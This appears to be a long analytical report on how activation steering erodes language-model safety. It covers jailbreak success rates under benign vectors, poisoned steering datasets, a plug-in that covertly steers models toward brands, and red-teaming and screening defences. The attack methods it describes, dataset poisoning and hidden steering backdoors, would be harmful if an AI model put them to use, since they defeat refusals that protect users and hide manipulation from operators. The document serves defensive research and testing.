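An attacker who can only send text may still benefit from steering if the operator has already applied it. A company might add a fixed vector to its chatbot's activations to stop it from refusing harmless questions, or to make its output easier for other software to read. Every user then talks to the steered model, usually without knowing it.

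Xiong and colleagues call the resulting loss of safety a "steering externality". They published a preprint in February 2026, and the machine-learning conference ICML later listed the paper for its 2026 meeting. In the ICML abstract, they add vectors for truthfulness and reasoning to the two in the preprint. They also write more cautiously that benign steering "can erode" a model's safety margin, rather than that it "systematically erodes" it. The figures below are from the preprint.

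### Two vectors made from harmless data

The first vector was meant to make models more compliant. Xiong and colleagues took 100 harmless questions from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions, and paired each with one reply that agreed to help and one that refused. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, and oriented that direction towards compliance.

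The second vector was meant to make models reply in JSON, a text format that programs can read. The researchers built it with 400 questions from a public test of instruction-following. They wrote each question with and without a request for JSON, then took the difference between the two versions' average activations. They used no harmful requests to build either vector.

The researchers applied each vector to three open-weight chat models and sent them 400 harmful requests from HarmBench. In one test they sent the requests as written, and in another they used CoP, an automated prompt attack that some of the researchers had developed earlier. The simulated attacker had text-only access throughout. The table gives the attack success rates.

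| Model | Requests as written: no steering | Compliance vector | JSON vector | With CoP: no steering | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 16% | 11.5% | 77% | 94.25% | 88.75% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2% | 38.5% | 20% | 71% | 81.25% | 79.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.25% | 25.5% | 15.5% | 71% | 93.5% | 90.25% |

Every steered model did worse than its unsteered version. Llama-3-8B went from answering 2% of plain harmful requests to answering 38.5%, so a person with no knowledge of jailbreaks could have got harmful answers from it fairly often. CoP had less room to improve, since it already succeeded against Llama-2-7B on 77% of requests. Even so, the compliance vector cut the share of requests that withstood the attack from 23% to under 6%. (The paper's text rounds the resulting success rate up to 95%.)

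Xiong and colleagues write in their conclusion that steering raised attack success to "up to 99%", but the highest rate in the paper's tables is 94.25%, for Llama-2-7B. The abstract's "over 80%" agrees with the tables and is the safer figure to cite.

Some of the supporting comparisons use only 50 requests. On Llama-2-7B, an attack called PAIR went from five successes to ten with the compliance vector and seven with the JSON vector. A third attack, TAP, went from ten successes to 17 with the compliance vector and 13 with the JSON vector. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, though both vectors increased the number of successes for both attacks.

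Another test used 50 requests on two newer models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and a version of Llama-3-8B with extra training against jailbreaks. When the requests were sent as written, the compliance vector raised the number of harmful answers from zero to three on gpt-oss-20B and from zero to one on the hardened Llama. With CoP, it raised the success rate from 62% to 84% on gpt-oss-20B and from 52% to 70% on the hardened Llama. The increase from 62% to 84% is unlikely to be chance, and it suggests that the problem is not limited to the older models in the main test.

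### What the operator gained

As the operator intended, the compliance vector reduced refusals of harmless questions on all three models, and the JSON vector increased the share of replies that were valid JSON. The compliance vector also improved general answer quality, measured by win rate against a reference model on 100 ordinary questions. Llama-2-7B's win rate rose from 0.31 to 4.67, Gemma-7B's from 2.38 to 3.88 and Llama-3-8B's from 2.51 to 2.79.

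Llama-3-8B gained little from the compliance vector and became much less safe. In one of the study's smaller tests, the vector cut refusals of harmless questions from 2% to zero. It also made the model answer more than a third of plain harmful requests. An operator who tracked only refusals of harmless questions and answer quality would have seen both improve and could reasonably have kept the vector.

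### Why the JSON result is stronger evidence

The compliance vector's effect on safety is not very surprising, since a developer who sets out to suppress refusal has some reason to expect it. Earlier work used the same kind of contrast to make models refuse more. Xiong and colleagues reversed the direction, so their vector is in effect a refusal vector with its sign changed. They built it from harmless questions, and the result shows that refusing a harmless question and refusing a harmful one have enough in common inside these models for one vector to suppress both.

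The researchers may also have tuned the vector in a way that favored harmful answers. They chose its strength on Llama-3-8B by looking for a setting that gave good answers to ordinary questions and few refusals. They call this second measure the "harmless refusal rate", but both the text and the figure's caption describe it as measured on harmful questions. If that is right, they picked the strength partly because it made the model answer harmful questions, and a developer who tuned only on harmless questions might have chosen a weaker setting.

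The JSON vector has neither problem, because its training pairs differ only in whether the user asks for a format, and its strength comes from a formula. No developer would expect a JSON formatting vector to affect whether a model helps with a crime, so the rise on Llama-2-7B from 0% to 11.5% is better evidence of an unintended effect than the larger rises from the compliance vector.

A second set of harmful questions, SorryBench, gives weaker support. Two automated judges both found that the JSON vector reduced refusals, but one measured a drop of 2 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model, and the other a drop of 3 to 5 points. The judges also disagreed about the unsteered Llama-3-8B, which refused 25% of the harmful questions according to the first and 86% according to the second.

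The tables also include no random vector of the same size for comparison. Korznikov and colleagues found that random vectors can break refusal too, so the JSON vector may do harm because it disturbs the model, not because it affects formatting. If so, the outcome for the operator would be the same, but a different formatting vector would be unlikely to help.

### How a small push leads to a harmful answer

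A language model usually commits itself to refusing or helping in the first few words of its reply. Once it has written "I'm sorry, but", a refusal is the natural continuation, and once it has written "Sure, here is", an answer is. Writing x for the request, y for the whole reply and k for the number of tokens in the opening,

P(y | x) = P(first k tokens | x) × P(remaining tokens | x, first k tokens)

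Steering can therefore change the whole reply by changing only whether the model opens with a refusal. Suppose a model opens without refusing 2% of the time, and 90% of those openings lead to a harmful answer. It then gives harmful answers 1.8% of the time. If steering raises the share of non-refusing openings to 40% and changes nothing else, the rate rises to 36%.

To look for this pattern, Xiong and colleagues had another model write harmful replies to HarmBench requests and kept the 125 that the classifier judged harmful. They ran these replies through the steered and unsteered models and compared the probabilities each gave for the next token, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence was largest over the first few tokens and then quickly settled at a lower level, for both vectors and both models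 they examined.

This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Later words are easier to predict because there is more text before them, so two versions of a model will tend to make similar predictions there anyway. A more direct test would be to steer only the opening of the reply, then only the rest, and compare the results.

Steering also changed how Llama-3-8B represented the requests themselves. Without steering, a simple classifier could tell harmful requests from harmless ones by their activations at every layer. With steering, the activations for many harmful requests moved towards those for harmless ones. On a two-dimensional map of one late layer, 60.8% of the harmful requests crossed the boundary between the two groups with the compliance vector, and 58.2% did with the JSON vector.

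These percentages may be unreliable because the mapping method (t-SNE) distorts distances and, as the paper acknowledges, the boundary drawn on the map is only illustrative. A request's position on the map also doesn't settle whether the model will answer it. Almost equal shares of requests crossed the boundary under the two vectors, but the model answered 38.5% of harmful requests with one and 20% with the other.

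Still, the picture can be turned into a simple model of what goes wrong. Suppose that the model computes a refusal score for each request by multiplying the activation h by a list of weights w, and refuses when the score is above 0. Steering replaces h with h + αv, so the score becomes

w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v)

Here w·v is the vector's alignment with refusal, and a negative value means that it pushes the model away from refusing. Take a harmful request with a score of 1.2, a steering strength of 4 and an alignment of −0.4 (all invented numbers). The new score is

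1.2 + 4 × (−0.4) = −0.4

which is below the threshold, so the model answers.

The same arithmetic shows how steering can help a prompt attack. A more blatant request might start with a score of 3. Steering lowers it by 1.6, to 1.4, and the model still refuses. Without steering, a clever prompt that lowers the score by 1.5 also fails. Steering and the prompt together bring the score to −0.1, and the model answers. An operator who tested the steered model on this request without the attack would see a refusal and miss that steering had removed more than half the safety margin.

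### Vectors for traits and for fine-tuned behavior

An operator might also steer a model for reasons other than formatting and compliance. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, published in the Findings of ACL 2026, tested steering vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), openness and a tendency to hallucinate, on six models. Li, Fastowski and their co-authors built each vector from multiple-choice questions by comparing the model's activations for answers that showed the trait with its activations for answers that did not.

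They then sent 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, either as written or with one of two simple text attacks. One forbids the model to apologise or use the usual refusal wording, and the other tells it to begin with a particular sentence. Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50. The larger Qwen models were safer than the smaller ones before steering, but steering changed them more.

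As one might expect, vectors for sycophancy and openness generally made models more willing to answer harmful requests. Less intuitively, a vector for coordinating with other AI systems made models safer. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights also strengthened refusals, but it made Qwen models refuse many harmless requests too. An operator could not have predicted these effects from the names of the traits, just as Ember customers could not have predicted a feature's effects from its label.

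The results quoted earlier for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model steered towards self-awareness come from the paper's opening figure. It shows a rise from 4% to 42% without an attack and to 80% with one. The 80% fits the other results, but the 42% is harder to reconcile with them. Elsewhere the paper describes changes without an attack as typically below 15 points, and the average change for this model was 3.3 points across all traits and strengths.

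A follow-up by two of the same researchers, *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (Li and Kasneci, 2026), adds to the doubt. They steered the same Qwen model towards self-awareness and two other traits. Without an attack, the success rate rose by an average of 5.2 points, even at the highest strength they tested. With an average that low, a rise of 38 points for one trait would require large falls for the others, which is impossible when the starting rate is close to zero. The two studies used different judges, and perhaps other settings differed too, but the 42% should not be taken as typical of steering without an attack.

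In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) studied vectors taken from fine-tuned models. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated areas. The researchers trained a model on insecure code, subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's, and added the average difference to the original model as a steering vector.

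Steering with the vector reproduced the bad behavior. On the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model gave coherent harmful answers to none before steering and 23% after, compared with 20% for the fine-tuned model the vector came from. The same pattern appeared on five other models, and steering did more damage than fine-tuning on all of them. However, these tests mostly measure whether a model answers harmful requests, which is closer to an ordinary jailbreak than to the broad change in behavior that the term originally described.

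This risk differs from that of the JSON vector because the training data was already bad. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect. An operator could run into the problem by copying a useful skill from a fine-tuned model without checking what else the model had learned. Cao and colleagues steered only the prompt and the first few tokens of the reply, and the model went on to write complete harmful answers, which also supports the idea that the opening of a reply matters most.

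### Whether overlap with the refusal direction is the cause

Researchers disagree about why vectors for unrelated purposes weaken refusal. The ACL audit blames their overlap with the refusal direction. It measures overlap by cosine similarity,

cos(v, r) = (v·r) / (‖v‖‖r‖)

which is 1 when the steering vector v and the refusal direction r point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. In the threshold example, a vector with a negative overlap is one that lowers the refusal score.

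For each model, the researchers plotted the overlap of the nine vectors against their effect on the attack success rate. With the attack that dictates the first sentence, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 on five of the six models, so the vectors most opposed to refusal tended to raise the success rate most. The exception was the smallest model, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen, which showed this pattern under the other attack and with no attack, but not under this one. Nine points per model is few, but the pattern holds across three model families.

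To test whether the overlap causes the change in attack success or only correlates with it, the researchers subtracted the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction and steered with what was left. The average change in attack success shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. If the overlap were the whole cause, attack success should have returned to its unsteered level.

Korznikov and colleagues reject overlap as the explanation for their results. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to a right angle. Their cosine similarity averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which is about 0.016 for a model with d = 4,096. Even a modest overlap, with a cosine similarity of −0.05 or lower, would occur in fewer than one in 1,000 random vectors, yet 387 of their 1,000 random vectors broke refusal on at least five requests.

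This argument is weaker than it looks, because a vector with even a small component opposite to the refusal direction can lower the refusal score if it is long enough. The size of the push depends on the vector's length and strength as well as its angle. About half of all random vectors have such a component, which is more than enough to account for 387 in 1,000.

The poor transfer described earlier is the better argument. If each vector worked by lowering a single refusal score, the model should have stopped refusing the requests closest to the threshold first, whichever vector was used, and vectors that made it comply with one request should usually have made it comply with the same others. Korznikov and colleagues found only faint signs of this, which suggests that the vectors disturb the model in many ways that a single score does not capture.

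Li and Kasneci provide further evidence that the standard refusal direction only partly explains why steering weakens refusal. For a given steering vector, they searched for one direction whose removal would make the steered model refuse harmful requests again. Removing it also had to preserve the trait the vector was meant to produce and avoid new refusals of harmless requests. The table gives attack success rates averaged over three traits and seven test conditions, six of which used a text attack.

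| Model | No steering | Original vector | Standard refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the standard direction undid nearly half the damage on the larger Qwen model but only about an eighth to a sixth of it on the other two models. Removing the learned direction undid almost all of the damage on Llama and more than all of it on the Qwen models. The Qwen results don't quite fit the study's explanation that steering vectors contain a separate harmful component. Removing only that component should have returned the models to their unsteered level, but they fell below it. What remained of the vector must therefore have pushed them towards refusal, which the search procedure rewards.

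The results on Llama 3.1 8B are also hard to explain with a single refusal score. If adding a vector lowers the score, subtracting it should raise it. Reversing the vectors did generally make attacks less successful on the Qwen models, but on Llama, both signs made several of the attacks more successful. Averaging over three traits could produce this if the traits had opposite effects, but it could also mean that pushing Llama's activations in almost any direction makes its refusals fail. Korznikov and colleagues ran their most detailed tests on the same model.

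Both sides can be right about their own vectors. Vectors for human-like traits often overlap noticeably with the refusal direction, and the audit shows that this overlap predicts their effects. Random vectors and most SAE features hardly overlap with it, so they must break refusal mainly in other ways. Li, Fastowski and their co-authors suggest that refusal may depend on several directions, as other researchers have found, and that later layers may turn a harmless-looking push into one that affects refusal.

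Overlap with one known direction doesn't explain the problem in general. The published version of the audit moves away from that explanation, attributing the problem in its abstract to a "latent subspace of refusal behaviour" rather than the preprint's "latent directions". An operator still has good reason to reject a vector with a strong negative overlap.

### Building a safer vector

Li and Kasneci's method is a possible remedy as well as evidence about the cause. It corrects a finished vector without changing the model's weights. The corrected vectors kept about 88% of their intended effect on the larger Qwen model and slightly exceeded the original effect on the other two models. With these vectors, the models also resisted three automated attacks that the search had not used, but they refused harmless, sensitive-sounding requests slightly more often, by about four percentage points at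 worst.

The method assumes that the useful part of a vector is separate from the harmful part. This is plausible for traits such as self-awareness, but less so for a compliance vector, whose purpose is to reduce refusals. An operator who removed everything that weakened refusal might have little of the vector left.

Xiong and colleagues tried to solve that problem by building a new vector from 50 harmless questions paired with helpful replies and 50 harmful requests paired with refusals. This mix was meant to show the model when to comply as well as how. They tested the vector only on Llama-3-8B.

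| Measure | No steering | Compliance vector | Mixed-data vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless questions refused | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| Harmful requests answered, no attack | 4% | 36% | 5% |
| Harmful requests answered, with CoP | 73% | 93% | 76% |

The mixed-data vector removed nearly all the damage. Some of the improvement under CoP may be chance, because the compliance vector reached 93% in this test but only 81.25% in the run with 400 requests. The difference without an attack is too large to be chance, and it closely matches the earlier result.

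Whether the new vector is still useful is much less clear. Refusals of harmless questions fell from 2% to 1%, which could be a difference of one or two questions. A vector that did nothing would have produced almost the same numbers. There is some reason to expect a weak vector, since the harmless examples pull towards compliance, the harmful ones pull towards refusal, and a fixed vector applies the same push to both. A fairer test would use a model that refuses many harmless questions, so that a working vector could noticeably reduce refusals.

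Even if the vector works as intended, it only restores roughly the safety the model had before steering. For Llama-3-8B, that level of safety stopped most plain harmful requests, but CoP still succeeded about three times out of four.

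## Steering vectors supplied by someone else

An operator who downloads a steering vector, or computes one from a published dataset, gives whoever made the vector or dataset some control over the steered model. That person needs no account with the operator's service and may never send it a request. If the vector makes the model less likely to refuse, anyone who uses the service, including that person, can get harmful answers with ordinary prompts.

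Vectors can do this without tampering, as the JSON vector did. But an attacker who tampers with a vector can choose the damage and hide it from the tests an operator is likely to run.

### From dataset to deployment

The table follows a shared vector from the texts behind it to the finished service.

| Step | What an attacker could change | Who could check, and how | What the check would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
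| Someone writes contrasting texts | The wording | Anyone who reads the published texts | Small changes that look like normal paraphrases |
| Someone computes the vector | The numbers | Anyone with the texts and the model, by recomputing it | Harmful changes in the texts themselves |
| The author publishes the file | The file, or a later version of it | The sharing site or the downloader, with a digital signature or a hash (a short fingerprint of the file) | A harmful file from its real author |
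| A library loads and applies the vector | Code in the file or the library | The library's developers and the operator, by reviewing code and refusing files that can run it | Harmful numbers in a safe file format |
| The operator puts the steered model into service | The recommended strength | The operator, by testing the steered model | Behavior that nobody thought to test |

People who chat with the finished service can't make any of these checks, since they see only its replies.

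### A poisoned dataset that reads normally

Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, tampered with datasets meant for four harmless uses, which were to make a model reply in Spanish, in French, in lowercase or in bold. Each dataset had 20 pairs of texts, a prompt with the style instruction and the same prompt without it. The researchers changed 4 to 6% of the tokens, about 120 per dataset, but did not change the instruction. Most changes replaced a word with a near-synonym, such as "short" with "concise". A few were odder, such as "recipe" with "receipt".

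The simulated attacker worked on a downloaded copy of Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.1 8B. The attack therefore requires white-box access to the same model the operator will steer, but not access to the operator's servers. Preparing one poisoned dataset took about ten minutes on one data-centre GPU.

The vector is the difference between two averages, so many small changes to the texts can add up. Suppose a state has two numbers, one for writing in lowercase and one for willingness to answer harmful requests. The clean texts average (5, 1) with the instruction and (1, 1) without it, which gives a vector of (4, 0). If poisoning moves the averages to (5, 2) and (1, 0), the vector becomes (4, 2). It still pushes the model towards lowercase as hard as before, but now also towards answering harmful requests.

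Anyone who recomputes the vector from the poisoned texts will get (4, 2) again, so a perfect match shows that the vector came from those texts, but not that the texts are clean. Aidakhmetov and colleagues assume that the attacker supplies a certificate to make this comparison easy, and the certificate would be genuine. Recomputing a vector is still useful against a cruder fraud, in which someone publishes clean texts with a vector made from something else.

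The researchers tested each vector on 100 harmful requests, and three language models voted on whether each reply was harmful. With the poisoned vectors, the steered models answered between 20% and 55% of the requests, depending on the model and style. With clean vectors at the same strength, the rate was below 11% in seven of the eight combinations of model and style and 25% in the other. Comparing the two rates separates the effect of the poisoning from the damage caused by ordinary steering. The gap was largest for the lowercase vector on Llama, where the rate was 4% with the clean vector and 55% with the poisoned one.

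On harmless prompts, the poisoned vectors produced the advertised style about as often as the clean ones. The rate changed by at most 11 percentage points, and the two largest changes were improvements. An operator who tested a vector on everyday questions would usually have seen nothing wrong. The exception was the lowercase vector for Gemma, which worked so poorly that a careful operator would have rejected even the clean version. Limiting the length of the added vector would not have helped much either, because in seven of the eight cases the poisoned vector was about as long as the clean one.

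These rates partly reflect the attacker's choice of strength. Aidakhmetov and colleagues assume that the operator uses the strength the attacker recommends, and for each vector they report the plausible setting that produced the most harmful answers. An operator who chose a weaker setting would probably get fewer harmful answers. They tested only models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

### Defences against poisoned texts

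An operator could ask a language model to flag suspicious texts in the dataset. When Aidakhmetov and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged 17 of 960 poisoned texts (1.8%) and none of the 320 clean ones. Eleven of the 17 came from one prompt about explaining a refrigerator to a child, in which a changed noun had accidentally produced something disturbing.

This check could be slightly more useful than the 1.8% suggests. Because it flagged no clean texts, an operator could reject a whole dataset over a single flag. The 960 texts came from 24 poisoned datasets, so this rule could have rejected up to 17 of the datasets, though the paper does not report the actual number. But an attacker could run the same check before publishing and remove any flagged texts.

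Inspecting the vector itself worked better. The clean vectors had cosine similarities between −0.10 and 0.10 with the anti-refusal direction (the refusal direction with its sign reversed), while the poisoned ones had similarities of 0.22 to 0.59. In the example above, the similarity rises from 0 to about 0.45, and subtracting the part along the anti-refusal direction turns (4, 2) back into (4, 0). On the real models, this subtraction undid an average of 82% of the increase in harmful answers and changed how often the intended style appeared by at most nine points.

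In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, removing the refusal component from untampered vectors reduced the disturbance but did not fully restore the models' safety. The poisoned vectors were probably easier to defend against, because the defence removed the one direction the attack targeted. Refusal appears to depend on several directions, so an attacker could target another.

Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested an attacker who tries to avoid detection only by staying under a similarity limit while still pushing in the same direction. For the lowercase vector on Llama, a limit of 0.10 cut the success rate from 55% to just under 6%, close to the clean vector's 4%. This is good evidence that the limit stops an attacker who relies on the known direction, but it doesn't show what would happen if the attacker instead looked for whatever changes produced the most harmful answers.

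Another approach is to make the averaging harder to manipulate. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, replaced some examples in steering datasets with random text, swapped their labels, or inserted examples of another behavior. On three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, steering mostly still worked until 10 to 20% of the pairs were corrupted. Beyond that, inserted examples could weaken the intended behavior and add the unwanted one, although the unwanted behavior sometimes did not appear on the two larger models.

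Anderson and colleagues then used a robust average, which gives less weight to examples far from the rest. This removed most of the damage when the inserted behavior was opposed to the intended one. When the two were similar, it sometimes made the damage worse by treating the good examples as outliers.

The 10 to 20% tolerance applies to examples, so it can't be compared directly with the 4 to 6% of tokens that the poisoning attack changed. The attack changed at most five tokens in any text, so 120 changes must have affected at least 24 of a dataset's 40 texts. A robust average relies on most examples being sound, so it would probably do little against this attack, though neither study tested this.

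### A plug-in with a hidden second purpose

*Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who publishes a working plug-in with a secret extra function. The attacker advertises it as a way to make a model refuse harmful requests more reliably, and it does. When a user asks for shopping advice, it also steers the model towards recommending a particular brand. The plug-in contains one vector for each job and a small program that chooses between them based on the model's activations. The attacker is an ordinary developer with consumer hardware who does not know which model people will use, so they prepare versions for several popular ones.

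The researchers tried six brands on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They report a success rate of up to 97.8% in the abstract, but they count a success whenever a reply to a neutral consumer question mentions the brand, and unsteered models often mention Nike or Coca-Cola anyway. Averaged over all the models and brands, the plug-in raised the rate from 33% to 82%. It also increased refusals of harmful requests on every model. The largest increase was on Mistral 7B, from 16% to 100%.

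A review that looks only for jailbreaks would miss this attack, which is not a jailbreak. An operator who tested the plug-in with harmful requests would have concluded that it made the model safer. To find the hidden function, the operator would have had to test subjects where someone could profit from influencing the answers, and compare the replies with the unsteered model's.

The attack also depends on the plug-in's code, because a steering vector at a fixed strength applies the same push to every request and cannot switch between two purposes. An operator who accepts only the vector's numbers and applies them with trusted code would rule out this design.

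Yan and colleagues also audited eight tools for loading steering vectors and found that none checks a signature or hash. An operator can easily compensate by recording the hash of the file it approved. Four of the tools, including vLLM-Lens, can also run code hidden in a file as they load it, which is more serious because an attacker who can run code on the operator's server has little need for a subtle vector. According to the audit, llama.cpp's format for control vectors does not have this problem.

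The paper offers much less evidence about defences. Yan and colleagues write that a defence called "Scrubbing", which suppresses unusual changes to the activations while the model runs, cut the attack's success by 80%, but they give neither a detailed design nor the results behind this figure. They also claim that existing detection methods can hardly identify the attack, but their audit shows only that the eight tools lack such methods.

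An attacker could also put the steering in the model's own code. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) studies code that adds a steering vector only when the input contains a secret trigger. Human reviewers can miss such code, so the researchers built a detector that learns from clean inputs how activations normally change between layers and flags anything unusual. The detector suits attacks that are inactive most of the time. It would be less useful against a poisoned vector that acts on every request, because an operator who calibrated the detector with the vector switched on would include the poisoned activations in its baseline.

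### Whether operators use other people's vectors

People who run open-weight models share vectors and datasets. Aidakhmetov and colleagues point to ready-made vectors on Hugging Face for several model families, including Llama 3 and Mixtral. *Creative Writing Control Vectors Integration for ExLlamaV2*, the documentation for an add-on to another inference program, tells users to download someone else's vectors. *AutoThink*, a guide to a tool that steers how models reason, names a shared Hugging Face dataset in its example settings. *EasySteer* (2025) presents a steering framework that comes with vectors for eight application areas. The framework is one of the four tools that Yan and colleagues found could run code from a file.

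Some users seem to download vectors with very little information about them. In April 2025, the Hugging Face page for schnapper79's *control_vectors* did not describe what the files did, yet it showed 90 downloads in the previous month.

The evidence for commercial use is much weaker. Aidakhmetov and colleagues give Ember as their commercial example, but Ember's customers chose from Goodfire's own features, and Goodfire had marked the service as deprecated four months before the paper appeared. Anderson and colleagues write that widely used products are adopting steering, but their source is a research paper on controlling character traits. None of these studies identifies a company that uses a stranger's vector to serve its customers, or reports finding a poisoned vector in circulation. For now, the people most exposed are probably hobbyists, researchers and the small firms that build on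 their tools.

Most operators also have little reason to take the risk. A steering dataset can be as small as 20 pairs of texts, which a developer could write in a day instead of trusting an outside author. Operators are more likely to rely on outsiders for large datasets and SAEs, which take far more work to replace.

### Checks that would catch the problem

An operator who still wants to use someone else's vector can start with a few simple checks. Rejecting files that contain anything but numbers prevents hidden code from running, and recording a hash lets the operator detect whether the file is later replaced. Comparing the vector with a known refusal direction should catch the poisoning attack in the form that Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested.

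The most informative check is to send harmful requests to the model with the vector switched on, at the strength the operator plans to use, and compare the replies with those of the unsteered model. Aidakhmetov and colleagues also conclude that operators must test shared vectors on harmful requests. Even a small test would have exposed their poisoned vectors. The least effective ones made the model answer about 20% of harmful requests. If each request has an independent 20% chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of seeing at least one in 20 requests is

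1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 99%

An attacker who expected this test could try to weaken refusal on only one subject. The operator would then detect the change only if the test included requests on that subject.

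## Red-teaming a model before it is offered with steering

An operator can check a shared vector by sending harmful requests to the model with and without the vector applied. The same comparison works for any service built on steering, but the number of steered models to test depends on the service. A chatbot with one fixed vector has only one, a menu of features creates thousands, and a service that lets users upload vectors creates more than anyone could test.

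### What to test under each arrangement

There seems to be no agreed standard for how many harmful answers should stop a release. In the table, "the limit" means the rate of harmful answers that the operator set as acceptable before testing began.

| What customers can do | Configuration to test | What the simulated attacker may do | Result that should block release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send text to an unsteered model | The finished service, with its system prompt and filters | Write any prompt, use any output controls or fine-tuning on offer, and add steering fields to requests | Harmful answers exceed the limit, or a steering field changes a reply |
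| Send text to a model with a fixed vector | The finished service with the vector on, at its final layers and strength | Write prompts and revise them after seeing the steered model's replies | Harmful answers exceed the limit, or are clearly more common than with the vector off |
| Choose features from a menu | The finished service with each feature, strength and combination that a request may contain | Write prompts and pick a different feature for each one | For too many requests, at least one permitted setting gets a harmful answer past the filters |
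| Upload vectors | The finished service with the most damaging vectors the operator's own staff can make | Write prompts and send any vector the API accepts | Harmful answers that get past the filters exceed the limit |

Even a service that doesn't offer steering needs one steering test, because the operator could install a plug-in such as vLLM-Lens and accidentally expose it to customers. The tester turns off random sampling and sends the same prompt twice, the second time with a large vector attached. The API should reject the second request or return the same reply as it did to the first. If the operator also steers the model privately and it stops refusing harmful requests, that alone is not a reason to block a text-only release.

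Xiong and colleagues advise developers to treat a fixed vector as a "patch" to the model's behavior. They recommend red-teaming the steered model before release and again whenever the vector, layers or strength changes. Small changes can matter because refusal can fail suddenly. In the earlier threshold example, a harmful request had a refusal score of 1.2, and each unit of strength lowered it by 0.4. The model refuses at a strength of 2.5, where the score is 0.2, but answers at 3.5, where the score is −0.2. A change to the weights or system prompt probably justifies a retest too, because it changes the activations that the vector acts on.

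The tester should run automated prompt attacks from scratch against the steered model rather than reuse prompts from a test of the unsteered model. These attacks refine each prompt using the target's replies, so the old prompts are tuned to the unsteered model.

A vector also has to be tested for safety, as well as for its intended effect. On Llama-2-7B, Xiong and colleagues' JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON from 61% to 74%. A product team would notice that at once, but without a safety test it would have missed the damage to the model's refusals. The paper suggests checking for other side effects, such as false statements, bias, leaks of private information and overconfidence, but did not measure them.

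The more requests a test uses, the lower the rate of harmful answers it can rule out. If a steered model gives no harmful answers to n independent requests, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A test with no harmful answers rules out rates above about 3% if it used 100 requests, and above about 0.75% if it used 400. Detecting a small increase also takes many requests. In a test of 100 requests, a rise from 2% to 5% is the difference between two harmful answers and five, which could easily be chance. With 400 requests, it is the difference between eight and 20, which probably isn't chance.

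### Screening a menu

Korznikov and colleagues tested 1,000 features on 100 requests, which takes 100,000 replies at one layer and one strength. They also compared three layers and six strengths, but only on a single request. Running the whole grid at every layer and strength would take

1,000 × 100 × 3 × 6 = 1,800,000 replies

A company could manage this. At ten replies a second, the job would take 50 hours, plus the time for a judge model to read the results. Services that let users steer from a menu usually fix the layer, which cuts the work to a third.

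Combinations of features take much longer to test. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs, so testing every pair on 100 requests at a single strength would require about 50 million replies, or 58 days at the same speed. Testing six strengths for each feature in a pair would take nearly six years. A host can therefore test its whole menu if it accepts one feature per request, but only a sample of the possible combinations if it accepts several.

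Another reason Korznikov and colleagues call comprehensive screening "practically infeasible" is that the set of possible harmful requests keeps growing. A feature that passes on 100 requests may still fail on the next one. Screening can lower the risk from a menu of features and estimate what remains, but it can't certify a feature as safe.

Suppose that the grid gives an average success rate of 2%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 of them would succeed at least once with probability

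1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

Real attempts are not independent, partly because some requests are easier to break than others. If half of the requests have a 4% chance per attempt and the other half never succeed, the average is still 2%, but fifty attempts would break 87% of the first half and none of the second, or about 44% overall. Similar features also tend to fail together, and repeating an identical request produces the same output if the software always picks the most probable token.

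For these reasons, 64% is too high an estimate for an attacker who tries features blindly, but a real attacker would learn from successes. If combining successful vectors quadrupled the success rate to 8%, the attacker would have about a 98% chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts.

The average success rate also doesn't show which features and requests account for the successes. Each grid in this table has 1,000 features, 100 requests and an average success rate of 2%.

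| Where the successes fall | Requests broken by the worst feature | Requests broken by at least one feature | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty features break every request, and the others break none | 100% | 100% | Remove the 20 features |
| Each feature breaks two requests, spread evenly over all 100 | 2% | 100% | Rely on other safeguards, or withdraw the menu |
| Every feature breaks the same two requests | 2% | 2% | Strengthen the model's refusals on those subjects |

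An operator should report the two middle columns along with the average. The share of requests that at least one feature breaks matters most for deliberate attacks, because an attacker needs only one feature that works on a given request. The worst feature matters more for accidents, because an ordinary customer might leave it on for months.

Korznikov and colleagues' revised results lie between the first two grids. The most effective feature made the model comply with 35 of the 100 requests, so an operator who saw only the 4.6% average would badly underestimate that feature. The tester should retest the highest-scoring features on new requests, though, since which feature ranks first out of 1,000 depends partly on the requests in the test.

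### Testing an upload service

A grid of tests cannot cover every vector a customer might upload, so the operator has to test the most damaging ones it can make. Its staff can read the model's activations, compute several refusal directions, and search for vectors that produce as many harmful answers as possible. They then send these vectors through the public API, under the same limits as customers.

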